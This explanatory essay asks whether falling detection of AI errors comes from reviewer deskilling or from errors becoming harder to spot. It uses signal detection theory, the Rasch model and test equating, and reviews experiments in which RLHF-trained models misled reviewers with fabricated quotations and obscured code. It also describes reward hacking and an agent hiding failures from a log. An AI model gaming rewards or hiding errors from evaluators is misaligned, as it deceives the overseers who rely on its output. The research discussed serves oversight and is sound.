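# Separating reviewer skill decline from AI errors becoming harder to spot

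## Why a falling detection rate has more than one explanation

Human review of AI output means having a person judge what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. The reviewer reads a piece of code, a medical report or an answer to a question and decides whether it is correct. Companies use reviewers to keep faulty work from reaching customers. AI developers also use them, because they train models partly on people's judgments of the models' output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world now call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings.

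If reviewers start catching a smaller share of errors, they may have become worse at reviewing, or the errors may have become harder to spot. Either change would lower the detection rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which happened.

In a hypothetical software team, an AI system writes most of the code, and an engineer reads each proposed change and either approves it or sends it back. Tests, an audit and failures in live use later reveal errors, including those the engineers let through, so the team can count how many were caught. In one year, 100 of the changes contained an error, and reviewers caught 70 of them. Two years and several model releases later, the team again finds 100 errors, but reviewers caught only 50.

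AI now writes most of the code shipped each week at a majority of U.S. technology companies, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026), which draws on a survey by the monitoring company New Relic. Engineers' work has shifted toward checking that code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls code review the primary human gate between an AI agent's output and the software people run.

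### How to score a reviewer

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers flag. In the case above, it fell from 70 percent to 50 percent, so the miss rate, the share they don't flag, rose from 30 percent to 50 percent.

Neither number means much without the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers flag as wrong. To calculate it, the team has to look at the good changes as well as the bad ones. If it reviewed 900 correct changes in the first year and its engineers sent back 90 of them, the false alarm rate was 10 percent. This rate matters because a reviewer can reach a detection rate of 100 percent by rejecting everything, but the false alarm rate would then also be 100 percent. An engineer who catches 70 percent of errors while rejecting 10 percent of good code is better at distinguishing good code from bad than one who catches 70 percent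 while rejecting 40 percent. This way of scoring people comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed to measure how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. Langer and colleagues apply it to people who oversee AI systems.

Reviewer skill is how well a person tells wrong outputs from correct ones when the outputs are held the same. If one engineer reviews easy code and another reviews hard code, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their detection rates comes from skill. The same is true when one engineer reviews code of different difficulty in two different years.

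The detection rate is also a share, not a count, so it is a poor guide to how much harm gets through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an agency that reviews applications. AI tools triple the number of applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals, even though each review has become more reliable. Likewise, the software team could hold its detection rate steady and still let more bugs through every year because it ships more code.

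### The reviewers may have lost skill

One explanation for the fall is that two years of leaning on AI have made the engineers worse at spotting errors. This is usually called deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided skill after a period of relying on AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a work on medical training, describes it as the atrophy, through disuse, of a skill that someone once had. Each decision to hand a task to the AI may be sensible and even efficient, but the person's skill declines as these decisions accumulate because they stop practising. By this definition, a new hire who never learned to find a certain sort of bug has not been deskilled, although a team full of such hires will also have a low detection rate.

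Many programmers worry about losing their skills. Futurism's *Software Engineers Say They're Losing the Ability to Code* quotes an experienced engineer who was frightened to find he had forgotten how to build a routine piece of software with a tool he knew. Such stories are anecdotes, and they are mostly about writing code, which is a different activity from reviewing it. Engineers who no longer write much code often review more than they ever did, and the practice might even sharpen their reviewing. The case for deskilling among reviewers also assumes that people recognise errors partly by drawing on what they learned from doing the work themselves. This is plausible, since a person who has spent a week tracking down a bug tends to recognise similar ones, but it could be true of radiology and false of code review, or the reverse.

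If the premise holds, using AI wears away the expertise people need to supervise it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents this as a central dilemma and adds that, as AI systems improve, people may have fewer opportunities and less incentive to build expertise in the first place.

*AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the training failures it discusses, because people who used to do well on an assessment now do badly. This is true when the assessment stays the same, as a standard examination does, but the software team can only assess its engineers on whatever errors the current model happens to make, and the model has changed several times. The engineers may not be able to tell by introspection either. A review of earlier research in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) includes a warning that AI assistants may impair people's skills in ways they cannot detect themselves.

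### The errors may have become harder to see

The other main explanation is that the engineers are as skilled as before, but the errors in the code have become harder to spot. Error difficulty is how hard an error is to notice for a reviewer of fixed skill. An error that crashes the program the first time anyone runs it is easy, while one that appears only when two customers save the same record at the same moment is hard. Help Net Security reports that AI-written code tends to be weak in areas such as unusual inputs, operations that run at the same time and calls to outdated interfaces, and that a reviewer who scans the source has little chance of spotting these gaps.

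A newer model can produce a harder mix of errors by making fewer easy ones, even if no individual error becomes harder to spot. Suppose the old model made 100 errors and reviewers caught 70. On the same amount of work, the new model avoids 40 of those 70 but still makes the 30 that reviewers missed. It makes 60 errors in total, and the same reviewers, with the same skill, catch 30, so the detection rate drops from 70 percent to 50 percent. If the team has also increased its output by two thirds, the totals are 100 errors and 50 catches, the same as in the invented case.

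OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes this sort of drift in ChatGPT, explaining that as the system becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler and harder for the people who rate its answers to spot. This is a developer's account of its own product, not a measurement, but the arithmetic makes it easy to believe.

Errors might also become harder to see because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people give feedback on samples of the model's output, often by picking the better of two answers. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments, so that it can score any new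 answer without a person's input. The third step is the reinforcement learning itself, in which the original model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model's score tracks raters' approval, which is not the same as truth. Suppose a rater compares two wrong answers to a hard question, one hesitant and the other confidently reasoned. If she cannot tell that both are wrong, she will quite likely prefer the confident one. The reward model picks up this pattern, and training then makes confident reasoning more common, even when the conclusion is false. Meanwhile, errors that raters notice earn low scores and become rarer, so after enough rounds, the remaining errors are disproportionately ones that raters missed. This can happen even if the model has no intent to deceive.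 OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* describes the worry that, because people struggle to find every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, models may end up producing what looks good to people.

Training on human feedback can produce errors that evaluators cannot see, even in very simple systems. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that developers trained this way to grasp an object. Because the raters watched only two-dimensional images, they could not tell the difference when the hand moved between them and the object and merely appeared to grasp it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a hypothetical software example, in which an agent runs commands on a user's computer and the human evaluator sees only a log file. If hiding a failure is easy enough, the agent gets the most approval by keeping it out of the log, and the evaluator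 consistently overrates the results.

RLHF may not explain much of the software team's trouble. Raters catch many errors, and training against those errors makes a model more accurate, so RLHF has both a good and a bad effect, and we can't tell from this argument alone which is larger. RLHF is also a smaller part of training than it was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one component among several, alongside a newer method that bases the reward on something a computer can verify, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. A model rewarded for passing automatic tests has no rater to please, but it can still learn to pass them without doing what the developers wanted because, as Lambert explains, strong optimisation tends to find any gap between the check and the goal. An engineer may also review a change less closely after seeing that it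 passed its tests.

AI errors can be persuasive even without training on human approval. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that human programmers go wrong in many different ways, through slips, overload or bad assumptions, and that a second person can often catch the fault by thinking differently. A language model builds code from probable continuations, so its faulty code tends to look plausible too. This is a good reason to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human errors, but a weaker reason to expect this year's AI errors to be harder to catch than those of two years ago, because the older model also produced probable text. The argument explains a decline over time only if the newer model is more fluent or makes its mistakes in less obvious places.

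### Other causes, and why it matters which one is right

The detection rate can also fall when reviewers are as skilled as before and errors are no harder to spot. As models improve, errors become rarer, and *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewers who have approved a long run of good code also come to trust it and put less effort into reviewing the next change.

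These explanations can all be true at once, and the same event tends to cause them. When a better model arrives, people rely on it more, and its remaining errors are fewer and stranger. So the team cannot rule out one explanation by finding support for another.

The reason for a falling detection rate matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. Engineers who have lost skill need practice without the AI. Practice will do little for engineers who are still skilled but face errors that no one could find by reading the code; they need better tools or a model with different training. If the problem is trust and inattention, the remedy is to change how the work reaches them. A wrong guess about the cause can make matters worse. An AI assistant that points out likely bugs might help a skilled reviewer catch subtle errors, but it might also take away the last bit of practice from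 a reviewer whose skill is already fading.

The stakes are even higher for AI developers, because RLHF trains the next model on its raters' judgments, including their mistakes. If the raters' skills have declined, a developer can retrain them or hire others. Hiring does not help if the errors have become too hard for any rater to spot, and OpenAI describes that difficulty as a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

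## Why the trend alone cannot tell the explanations apart

The software team has only two detection rates, 70 percent in the first year and 50 percent two years later. Exam boards have long dealt with the same kind of problem. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, describes a 40-question test with an average score of 27 one year and 30 another, with different questions each time. The later students may know more, the later questions may be easier, or both, and no one can tell which from the scores alone. Similarly, the team's detection rate may have fallen because the engineers became worse at spotting errors, because the errors became harder to spot, or both.

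### The Rasch model

Test theory, the study of how to measure people's abilities from their answers, has a simple model that shows what information is missing. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proposed it for intelligence tests. He gave each person one number and each question another, and made the chance of a correct answer depend on those two numbers and nothing else. For reviewing, the person's number is the reviewer's ability, a, and the question's number is the error's difficulty, b. The chance that the reviewer catches the error is

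1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is a constant, about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is one unit lower, 27 percent. The chance gets close to 0 or 100 percent but never reaches either.

Rasch wanted to compare two people without the result depending on which questions he used. In his model, if engineers Ana and Ben review the same errors, the estimated gap between their abilities should be the same, apart from chance, whether those errors are easy or hard. But he confined his theory to cases where everyone faces the same set of questions. The software team doesn't meet this condition, because its engineers saw one set of errors in the first year and a different set two years later.

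### Why both explanations fit the data

Suppose the team has a perfect record of which engineer looked at each error and whether she caught it. In the baseline case, nothing has changed by the second year, so each engineer still has ability a and the errors still have difficulties b. From this baseline, the detection rate can fall in two ways.

If the engineers have lost skill, every engineer's ability a falls by 0.85, and the gap between ability and an error's difficulty b becomes (a − 0.85) − b. If the errors have become harder, every error's difficulty rises by 0.85 while the engineers' abilities stay the same, and the gap becomes a − (b + 0.85), which is the same number. Each engineer's chance of catching a given error is therefore the same under both explanations, so any pattern of catches and misses is equally likely under both.

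The same holds for any mixture of the two. The table shows a typical engineer, whose ability starts at 0.85, and a typical error, whose difficulty starts at 0.

| What happened by the second year | Ability a | Difficulty b | Gap a − b | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same as first year) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Engineers lost skill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Errors became harder | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
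| Some of each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Engineers improved, errors became much harder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a falling detection rate is a sign of deskilling, because the engineers in it have become more skilled.

In statistical terms, ability and difficulty are not separately identified. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) explains that only their difference matters in the Rasch model, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. This is harmless within a single year, where the zero point of the scale can be set anywhere. But when two years have nothing in common, each has its own zero point, and the record contains no measurement that connects them.

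Collecting more of the same data doesn't help either. With a thousand errors a year, both detection rates could be estimated more precisely, but the explanations would still fit equally well. Adding more years makes the problem slightly worse, because each year brings another unknown shift. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which deals with international comparisons of students, describes the same ambiguity in its model, where each group can have its own shift unless the analyst adds an assumption to rule that out.

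Analysts can easily overlook this because statistical software will usually produce an answer anyway. The manual for Winsteps, a program that fits Rasch models, includes an example in which Russian students answer Russian questions and American students answer American ones. If the Russians score higher, they may be more able or their questions may be easier. Winsteps' *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data* warns that the program will still report ability estimates for both groups, even though the estimates can't be compared.

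The answer then depends on a convention that the analyst may not have thought about. *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* (2022), for example, fixes the scale by setting the average difficulty of the questions to zero. Doing this separately for each of the team's two years would assume that the errors had not become harder, so the model would attribute the whole fall to lost skill. Setting the engineers' average ability to zero in each year would instead lead the model to attribute the whole fall to harder errors. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, accepts such constraints as a last resort but warns that they are always partly arbitrary.

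A milder version of the problem occurs in real data on AI agents. *CurveShift* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate together how much ability helps on hard tasks and whether newer agents do better or worse on those tasks than their ability would predict. Because newer agents tended to be more able, a change in one estimate could offset a change in the other. The estimated shift for newer agents was positive or negative depending on how the researchers wrote the model and where the calculation started.

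### What breaks the tie

The team needs something that stayed the same between the two years, either errors or reviewers.

Exam boards usually put some of the same questions in both years' tests. Kolen and Brennan, in *Nonequivalent Groups*, call this the common-item nonequivalent groups design. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces it to the SAT, the American college admissions test, which began using it in 1941.

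Kolen illustrates the reasoning with two 100-question tests that share 20 questions. Group A averages 72 on its test and Group B averages 77 on the other. This could mean that Group B is better or that its test was easier. On the 20 shared questions, Group A gets 65 percent right and Group B gets 75 percent. Group B therefore seems stronger by about 10 percentage points but scored only 5 points higher on the whole test, which suggests that its test was about 5 points harder, though Kolen calls this a considerable oversimplification and notes that a proper statistical method might even reverse the conclusion about which test was harder. The choice of method also matters. Kolen and Brennan's *Linear Equating Models for the Common-item Nonequivalent-Populations Design* compares two standard methods and shows that one gives more weight than the other to differences between the groups.

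The software team could do the same with a frozen error set, a stored collection of wrong and correct outputs that it shows to the engineers unchanged at later dates. Since the errors stay the same, any change in how many the engineers catch should come from the engineers.

This only works if the old errors are as hard as they used to be. Engineers may remember them, which makes them easier, or the code may be in a style that nobody uses any more, which makes them harder. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) deals with questions that are harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. If every question might have shifted in this way, the analyst again cannot separate ability from difficulty without some further assumption. Knowing even one question that has not shifted would be enough to separate them. The team could probably spot a single old error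 that had become much easier than the others, but not a shift that affected all of them equally, because that would look exactly like a change in skill.

The other solution is to find reviewers whose skill hasn't changed. Test makers do this as well. *Common-person equating with the Rasch model* reports on 14 versions of a reading test that shared no questions. Linking the versions through the abilities of the people who took them gave practically the same results as a method based on question difficulty.

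Having the same engineers in both years is not enough to separate skill decline from harder errors. A student who takes two reading tests close together probably reads about equally well on both, but the team can't assume its engineers' skill has stayed the same, because that is what it wants to find out. Suppose Ben has kept writing code by hand, while Ana has relied heavily on AI. In the first year, each catches 70 percent of the errors. Two years later, on the new errors, Ben catches 59 percent and Ana catches 50. If Ben's skill is unchanged, his 11-point drop measures how much harder the errors have become, and the 9-point gap between him and Ana measures how much skill she has lost.

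If Ben's skill may have changed too, the comparison still shows that Ana has lost ground relative to him, because both reviewed the same errors. It doesn't show how much skill they may both have lost. To use Ben as a reference, the team needs evidence that his skill is stable, most obviously from testing him on old errors. A reference panel, a group of reviewers who measure the difficulty of new errors, needs the same check.

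### Splitting the 20-point fall

If the mixture in the table above is the true explanation, the engineers lost 0.35 of ability and the errors became 0.50 harder. Combining each year's skill with each year's errors gives four detection rates.

| | First-year errors (b = 0) | Second-year errors (b = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year skill (a = 0.85) | 70% | 59% |
| Second-year skill (a = 0.50) | 62% | 50% |

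The loss of skill alone would have lowered the detection rate from 70 to 62 percent, and the harder errors alone would have lowered it to 59 percent. Together they lowered it to 50 percent.

The split of the 20-point drop between the two causes depends on which change is counted first. Moving down the grid and then across attributes 8 points to the loss of skill (70 to 62) and 12 to the harder errors (62 to 50). Moving across and then down attributes 11 points to the harder errors (70 to 59) and 9 to the loss of skill (59 to 50). Both routes are correct, so the loss of skill accounts for 8 to 9 points and the harder errors for 11 to 12, with no single right answer in percentage points.

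The model's curve is steepest at 50 percent and flattens towards either end, so a small loss of ability lowers an engineer's catch rate by more percentage points if she is catching half of the errors than if she is catching 70 percent. Whichever change comes second acts on a steeper part of the curve and lowers the rate slightly more than it would have alone.

On the model's own scale, the order in which the two changes are applied makes no difference. The scale is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of catching an error divided by the chance of missing it. At 70 percent the odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.33, which is 0.85 on the scale. Losing 0.35 of ability multiplies the odds by 0.70, and adding 0.50 of difficulty multiplies them by 0.61. In either order, the result is odds of about 1, or a 50 percent chance. Lost skill therefore accounts for 0.35 of the 0.85 fall, or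 41 percent, and harder errors account for the other 0.50, or 59 percent. If a study reports a split only in percentage points, readers should check which order the study used, although it won't matter much with changes of this size.

The team can't fill in the whole grid. It already has the top left and bottom right cells, which are its detection rates for the two years. If it kept the old errors, it can get the bottom left cell by asking today's engineers to review them. The top right cell needs engineers with first-year skill to review errors that didn't exist until after that year, so the team can only approximate it with someone like Ben.

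If the Rasch model holds, the team can calculate the missing cell from the other three. In ability units, 70 percent is 0.85, 62 percent is 0.50 and 50 percent is 0. The engineers have lost 0.35 of ability, and adding that back to the second-year result of 0 gives 0.35, a detection rate of 59 percent. Exam boards are missing the same kind of data, since nobody in Group A takes Group B's test. Moses points out that the common-item design depends on assumptions about how each group would have done on the test it didn't take.

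The estimate in the bottom left cell also has to be precise to be useful. It would be 50 percent if lost skill caused the whole fall and 70 percent if harder errors did, so any mix of the two gives a value within a 20-point range. If the team shows its engineers 100 old errors and they catch 62, sampling error means the true rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 72 percent, which covers nearly the whole range. To narrow the margin to 3 points either way, the team would need about a thousand independent judgments.

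### When reviewers flag less

The Rasch model treats every miss as a sign of low ability or high difficulty. But an engineer may also miss more errors because she has become less willing to send code back. Signal detection theory (Green and Swets, 1966) gives each reviewer two numbers, one for how well they can tell errors from correct code and one for how much evidence they need before sending code back. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the distinction with a radiologist, whose decision to report a tumour depends on both what she finds on the scan and how much evidence she requires.

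In signal detection theory, every output gives the reviewer a noisy impression of how wrong it looks, so some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. On a graph, the impressions from correct outputs form one bell curve, and those from wrong outputs form another further to the right. The reviewer's sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* defines it the same way, as the difference between the average response with a signal and without one. The flagging threshold is how wrong an output has to look before the reviewer flags it.

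Both can be worked out from the detection rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z of 50 percent is 0 and z of 84 percent is about 1. A threshold of 0 is halfway between the two curves, and a positive threshold means the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging anything.

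An engineer with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a threshold exactly halfway flags 77 percent of wrong outputs and 23 percent of correct ones. If she raises her threshold by half a standard deviation, perhaps because the AI has been reliable lately and she has come to trust it, she flags 60 percent of wrong outputs and 11 percent of correct ones. Her detection rate has dropped by 17 points, but her sensitivity is still 1.5, so she can tell good code from bad as well as before.

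A shift in threshold could explain the software team's entire fall in detection, with no lost skill and no harder errors. In the first year its engineers caught 70 percent of errors and sent back 10 percent of good changes, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.8. Two years later they catch 50 percent of errors, and the sensitivity this implies depends on how many good changes they now send back. If they send back only 3.5 percent, their sensitivity is still 1.8 and only their threshold has changed. If they still send back 10 percent, their sensitivity has dropped to about 1.3, and if they send back 20 percent, it has dropped to about 0.8.

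A team that doesn't record false alarms therefore can't interpret a fall in its detection rate, even if it counts errors carefully. Many teams probably don't record them, because missed errors tend to be noticed when something breaks, whereas nobody files a bug report when an engineer needlessly sends back a good change.

False alarms help to rule out a change in threshold, but they don't separate lost skill from harder errors. Sensitivity depends on both the reviewer and the code, so it may fall because the engineer has become worse at noticing what is wrong, or because the new model's bad code looks more like its good code. If the new model writes correct code in an unfamiliar style, engineers may also start to send more of it back, which would lower their measured sensitivity even if they had lost no skill and the errors were no harder to spot. The team therefore needs to freeze correct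 outputs as well as wrong ones.

### Where the model is too simple

The Rasch model leaves out some things that are easy to add. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) gives a more general formula:

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−A(a − b)))

The number c is the minimum chance of catching an error. An engineer who sends back one change in ten at random will catch about 10 percent of errors, even those nobody could see. The number A is a slope that can differ between errors, since some separate strong reviewers from weak ones more sharply than others. The Rasch model is the special case in which c is 0 and A is 1. Adding c and A makes the model more realistic, but it still can't separate lost skill from harder errors, because ability and difficulty enter the formula only through the difference between them.

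Rasch also assumed that a person's earlier answers don't affect later ones, and he set learning and adaptation aside as a separate problem. But reviewers learn and get tired. An engineer reading her fortieth code change of the day may be less able than she was that morning, and in the model this drop would appear as a difference in skill or difficulty.

A bigger problem is that skill has several parts. An engineer can get worse at spotting one kind of error and stay as good at spotting another, and Rasch himself allowed for people and questions that need several numbers each. In Kolen's example, Group A gets 70 percent of one type of question right and 80 percent of another, while Group B gets 80 and 70. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both groups score 75 percent. But if three quarters of the shared questions are of the first type, Group A scores 72.5 percent on them and Group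 B scores 77.5, so Group B wrongly appears stronger.

The same thing could happen to the software team on a larger scale. Suppose that in the first year its engineers catch 70 percent of routine bugs and 70 percent of timing bugs, which appear only when two operations run at once. Two years later they still catch 70 percent of routine bugs but only 30 percent of timing bugs. Nine in ten of the old model's errors were routine and the rest were timing bugs, while the new model's errors are half routine and half timing. The engineers' overall detection rate has therefore fallen from 70 to 50 percent. When the team tests them on the old errors, they catch 66 percent, because so few of those are timing bugs.

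The team would see a drop of only 4 points on the old errors and conclude that most of the 20-point fall came from harder errors. Using the Rasch model to fill in the missing cell, it would estimate that the first-year engineers would have caught about 55 percent of the new errors. In fact they would have caught 70 percent, so the new errors would have been no harder for them. The fall happened because the engineers lost a skill that the old errors hardly tested.

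Moses reports that test makers try to avoid this by choosing shared questions that represent the whole test, and that they have long aimed for at least 20 shared questions or 20 percent of the test. The team can only partly follow this advice. It can weight its frozen set towards timing bugs if the old model made enough of them. But if the new model makes a kind of error that the old one never made, nobody knows how well the first-year engineers would have spotted it.

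## Experiments on whether training to please raters makes errors more convincing

The software team can't show its new errors to the engineers it had two years ago. An experimenter can get around this by showing the same people the output of two models and comparing how many errors they catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) did this with models before and after RLHF, and people missed far more errors in the post-RLHF output. Other researchers have cited the paper as a natural example of AI learning to mislead people, but a later re-examination of the code casts doubt on how natural it is.

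### How approval training can hide errors

Wen's team distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers really want, such as a correct answer, and measuring it takes either experts with no time limit or a thorough set of tests. The human reward is one person's judgment under a time limit. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment, usually from a reward model. Reinforcement learning directly raises only the training reward, and the other two may or may not rise with it.

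Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises but what it is meant to measure does not improve. This often does little harm because people can see that the result is bad. For example, one older system earned high scores for summaries that people could barely read. Reward hacking is more serious if the outputs that exploit flaws in the reward also fool people, which is plausible because the reward is learned from people and may share their weaknesses.

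Some simple arithmetic shows when training is likely to go this way. The share of outputs that raters approve is

(share correct × approval rate for correct outputs) + (share wrong × miss rate)

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 60 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 50 percent. Raising accuracy by one percentage point adds only 0.2 points of approval, because it replaces answers that had a 40 percent chance of approval with ones that have a 60 percent chance. Raising the miss rate (the share of wrong answers that raters approve) by one point adds 0.5 points, because half of the answers are wrong.

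With sharper raters, who approve 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, an extra point of accuracy adds 0.8 points of approval, more than an extra point on the miss rate does. With raters who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones at all, extra accuracy adds nothing, and the model can gain approval only by being more convincing. If 90 percent of the model's answers are already correct, an extra point on the miss rate adds only 0.1 points. The effect of training also depends on how easily the model can change its accuracy and the miss rate, which this arithmetic leaves out.

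Raters may be less discerning than developers assume. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare texts and then secretly swapped their preferences. Participants missed 91 percent of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the preference labels before the reward signal halved, yet the usual accuracy check on the reward model barely changed. A developer relying on that check might therefore not notice that its raters had become worse.

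### The same reviewers, before and after training

Wen's team used two tasks. In the QuALITY task, the model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the APPS task, the model wrote Python programs to solve programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. The models had about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024.

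The experiments used three training set-ups, two for reading questions and one for programming. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind, which the team calls the task-specific reward. The other, the general reward, was trained to imitate preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so it rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This was meant to resemble how people check code, since reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, fairly close to the 0.63 between one reviewer and another and higher than the 0.49 between reviewers' verdicts and true correctness.

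Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The team had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly in a trial, including some who simply agreed with the model. It paid reviewers more for correct verdicts.

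The reviewers did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. This is why lost skill can't explain the results. Each reviewer brought the same ability to both models' outputs, so in the Rasch model a stays the same and only b can differ. Nor could reviewers trust one model more because of its reputation, since they didn't know which was which. To make the comparison fairer still, the team calculated the miss rate only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. (Wen's team calls an approved wrong answer a false positive, which here is a miss.)

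| Set-up | Rise in approval | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Mistaken verdicts before | Mistaken verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, so the model gained approval without getting much better at the task. In programming, the detection rate fell from about 70 to 52 percent, close to the fall from 70 to 50 in the invented software team example. If the Rasch model holds, errors became about 0.8 units harder to detect in programming and 1.0 units harder in both reading set-ups.

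Reviewers becoming readier to approve everything can't fully explain their mistakes under the task-specific reward. The team didn't report false alarms separately, which would have helped test this directly, but after training, reviewers' verdicts were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. When about half the answers are correct, approving more readily can raise the error rate to about 50 percent but no further. The arguments themselves must have been pushing reviewers towards the wrong verdict.

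The result also doesn't seem to come from a few gullible reviewers or from a lack of effort. Mistakes rose for 71 percent of reviewers with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general reward and 90 percent in programming. Reviewers used their full three minutes on the reading questions under both conditions. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with ten reviewers and a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

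Wen's team also ran a control in which it trained the models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Accuracy improved, and the miss rate rose much less. This supports the view that the flawed reward caused the larger rise in missed errors, although the scoring favors the control on the reading questions. Reviewers rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and the team counted "unsure" as not approving. The control model's explanations were often unconvincing and left reviewers unsure, so the team counted some errors as caught when reviewers had not rejected the answer.

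The reviewers also had only three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read. They had to rely on the model's argument, so the experiment measured how hard the errors were to spot in a hurry. An engineer who can spend an hour on a code change might not be fooled as easily.

### How the wrong answers got through

On the reading questions, the models made up evidence both before and after training, but it was more convincing afterwards. Before training, reviewers sometimes found the evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, one model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reviewer wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained models also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could fool even a reviewer who looked them up.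 Their arguments were more consistent too. An untrained model might begin by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, which revealed the error.

In programming, wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed only 27 percent of the tests in the dataset and the untrained model's passed 58 percent. Yet the reviewer could easily find the error in the untrained model's program, because the code was neatly divided into parts and only one contained the error. The trained model's program was a hard-to-follow set of nested loops, so the reviewer relied on writing tests, and the program passed them all.

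The trained model also made fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and its remaining errors were better hidden. Both changes made errors harder to spot, and both might affect the software team.

A method for detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity did no better than the reviewers. It scored 99.3 (50 is chance) on a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did not do much better than chance on the models in this experiment.

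### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. Their copy of the trained model picked the same letter about 98 percent of the time. The model that Wen's team had supplied as a starting point already chose B in 88.5 percent of cases.

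The reason seems to be that the model could rarely see enough of the story to answer. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna's team gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, both the full and the shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for about 86 to 88 percent of examples. To check GPT-4o's reading, the team had it answer the questions from the full passages, and it was right more than 90 percent of the time.

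The reward model was worse off because it didn't see the story. It scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. In the arithmetic above, it corresponds to a rater who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, so accuracy earned no reward. The model being trained couldn't have been very accurate anyway, so it could raise its reward only by writing arguments that sounded right.

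Chandna's team then repeated the training for the reading questions with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52 to about 50. The training reward and true accuracy now rose together, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

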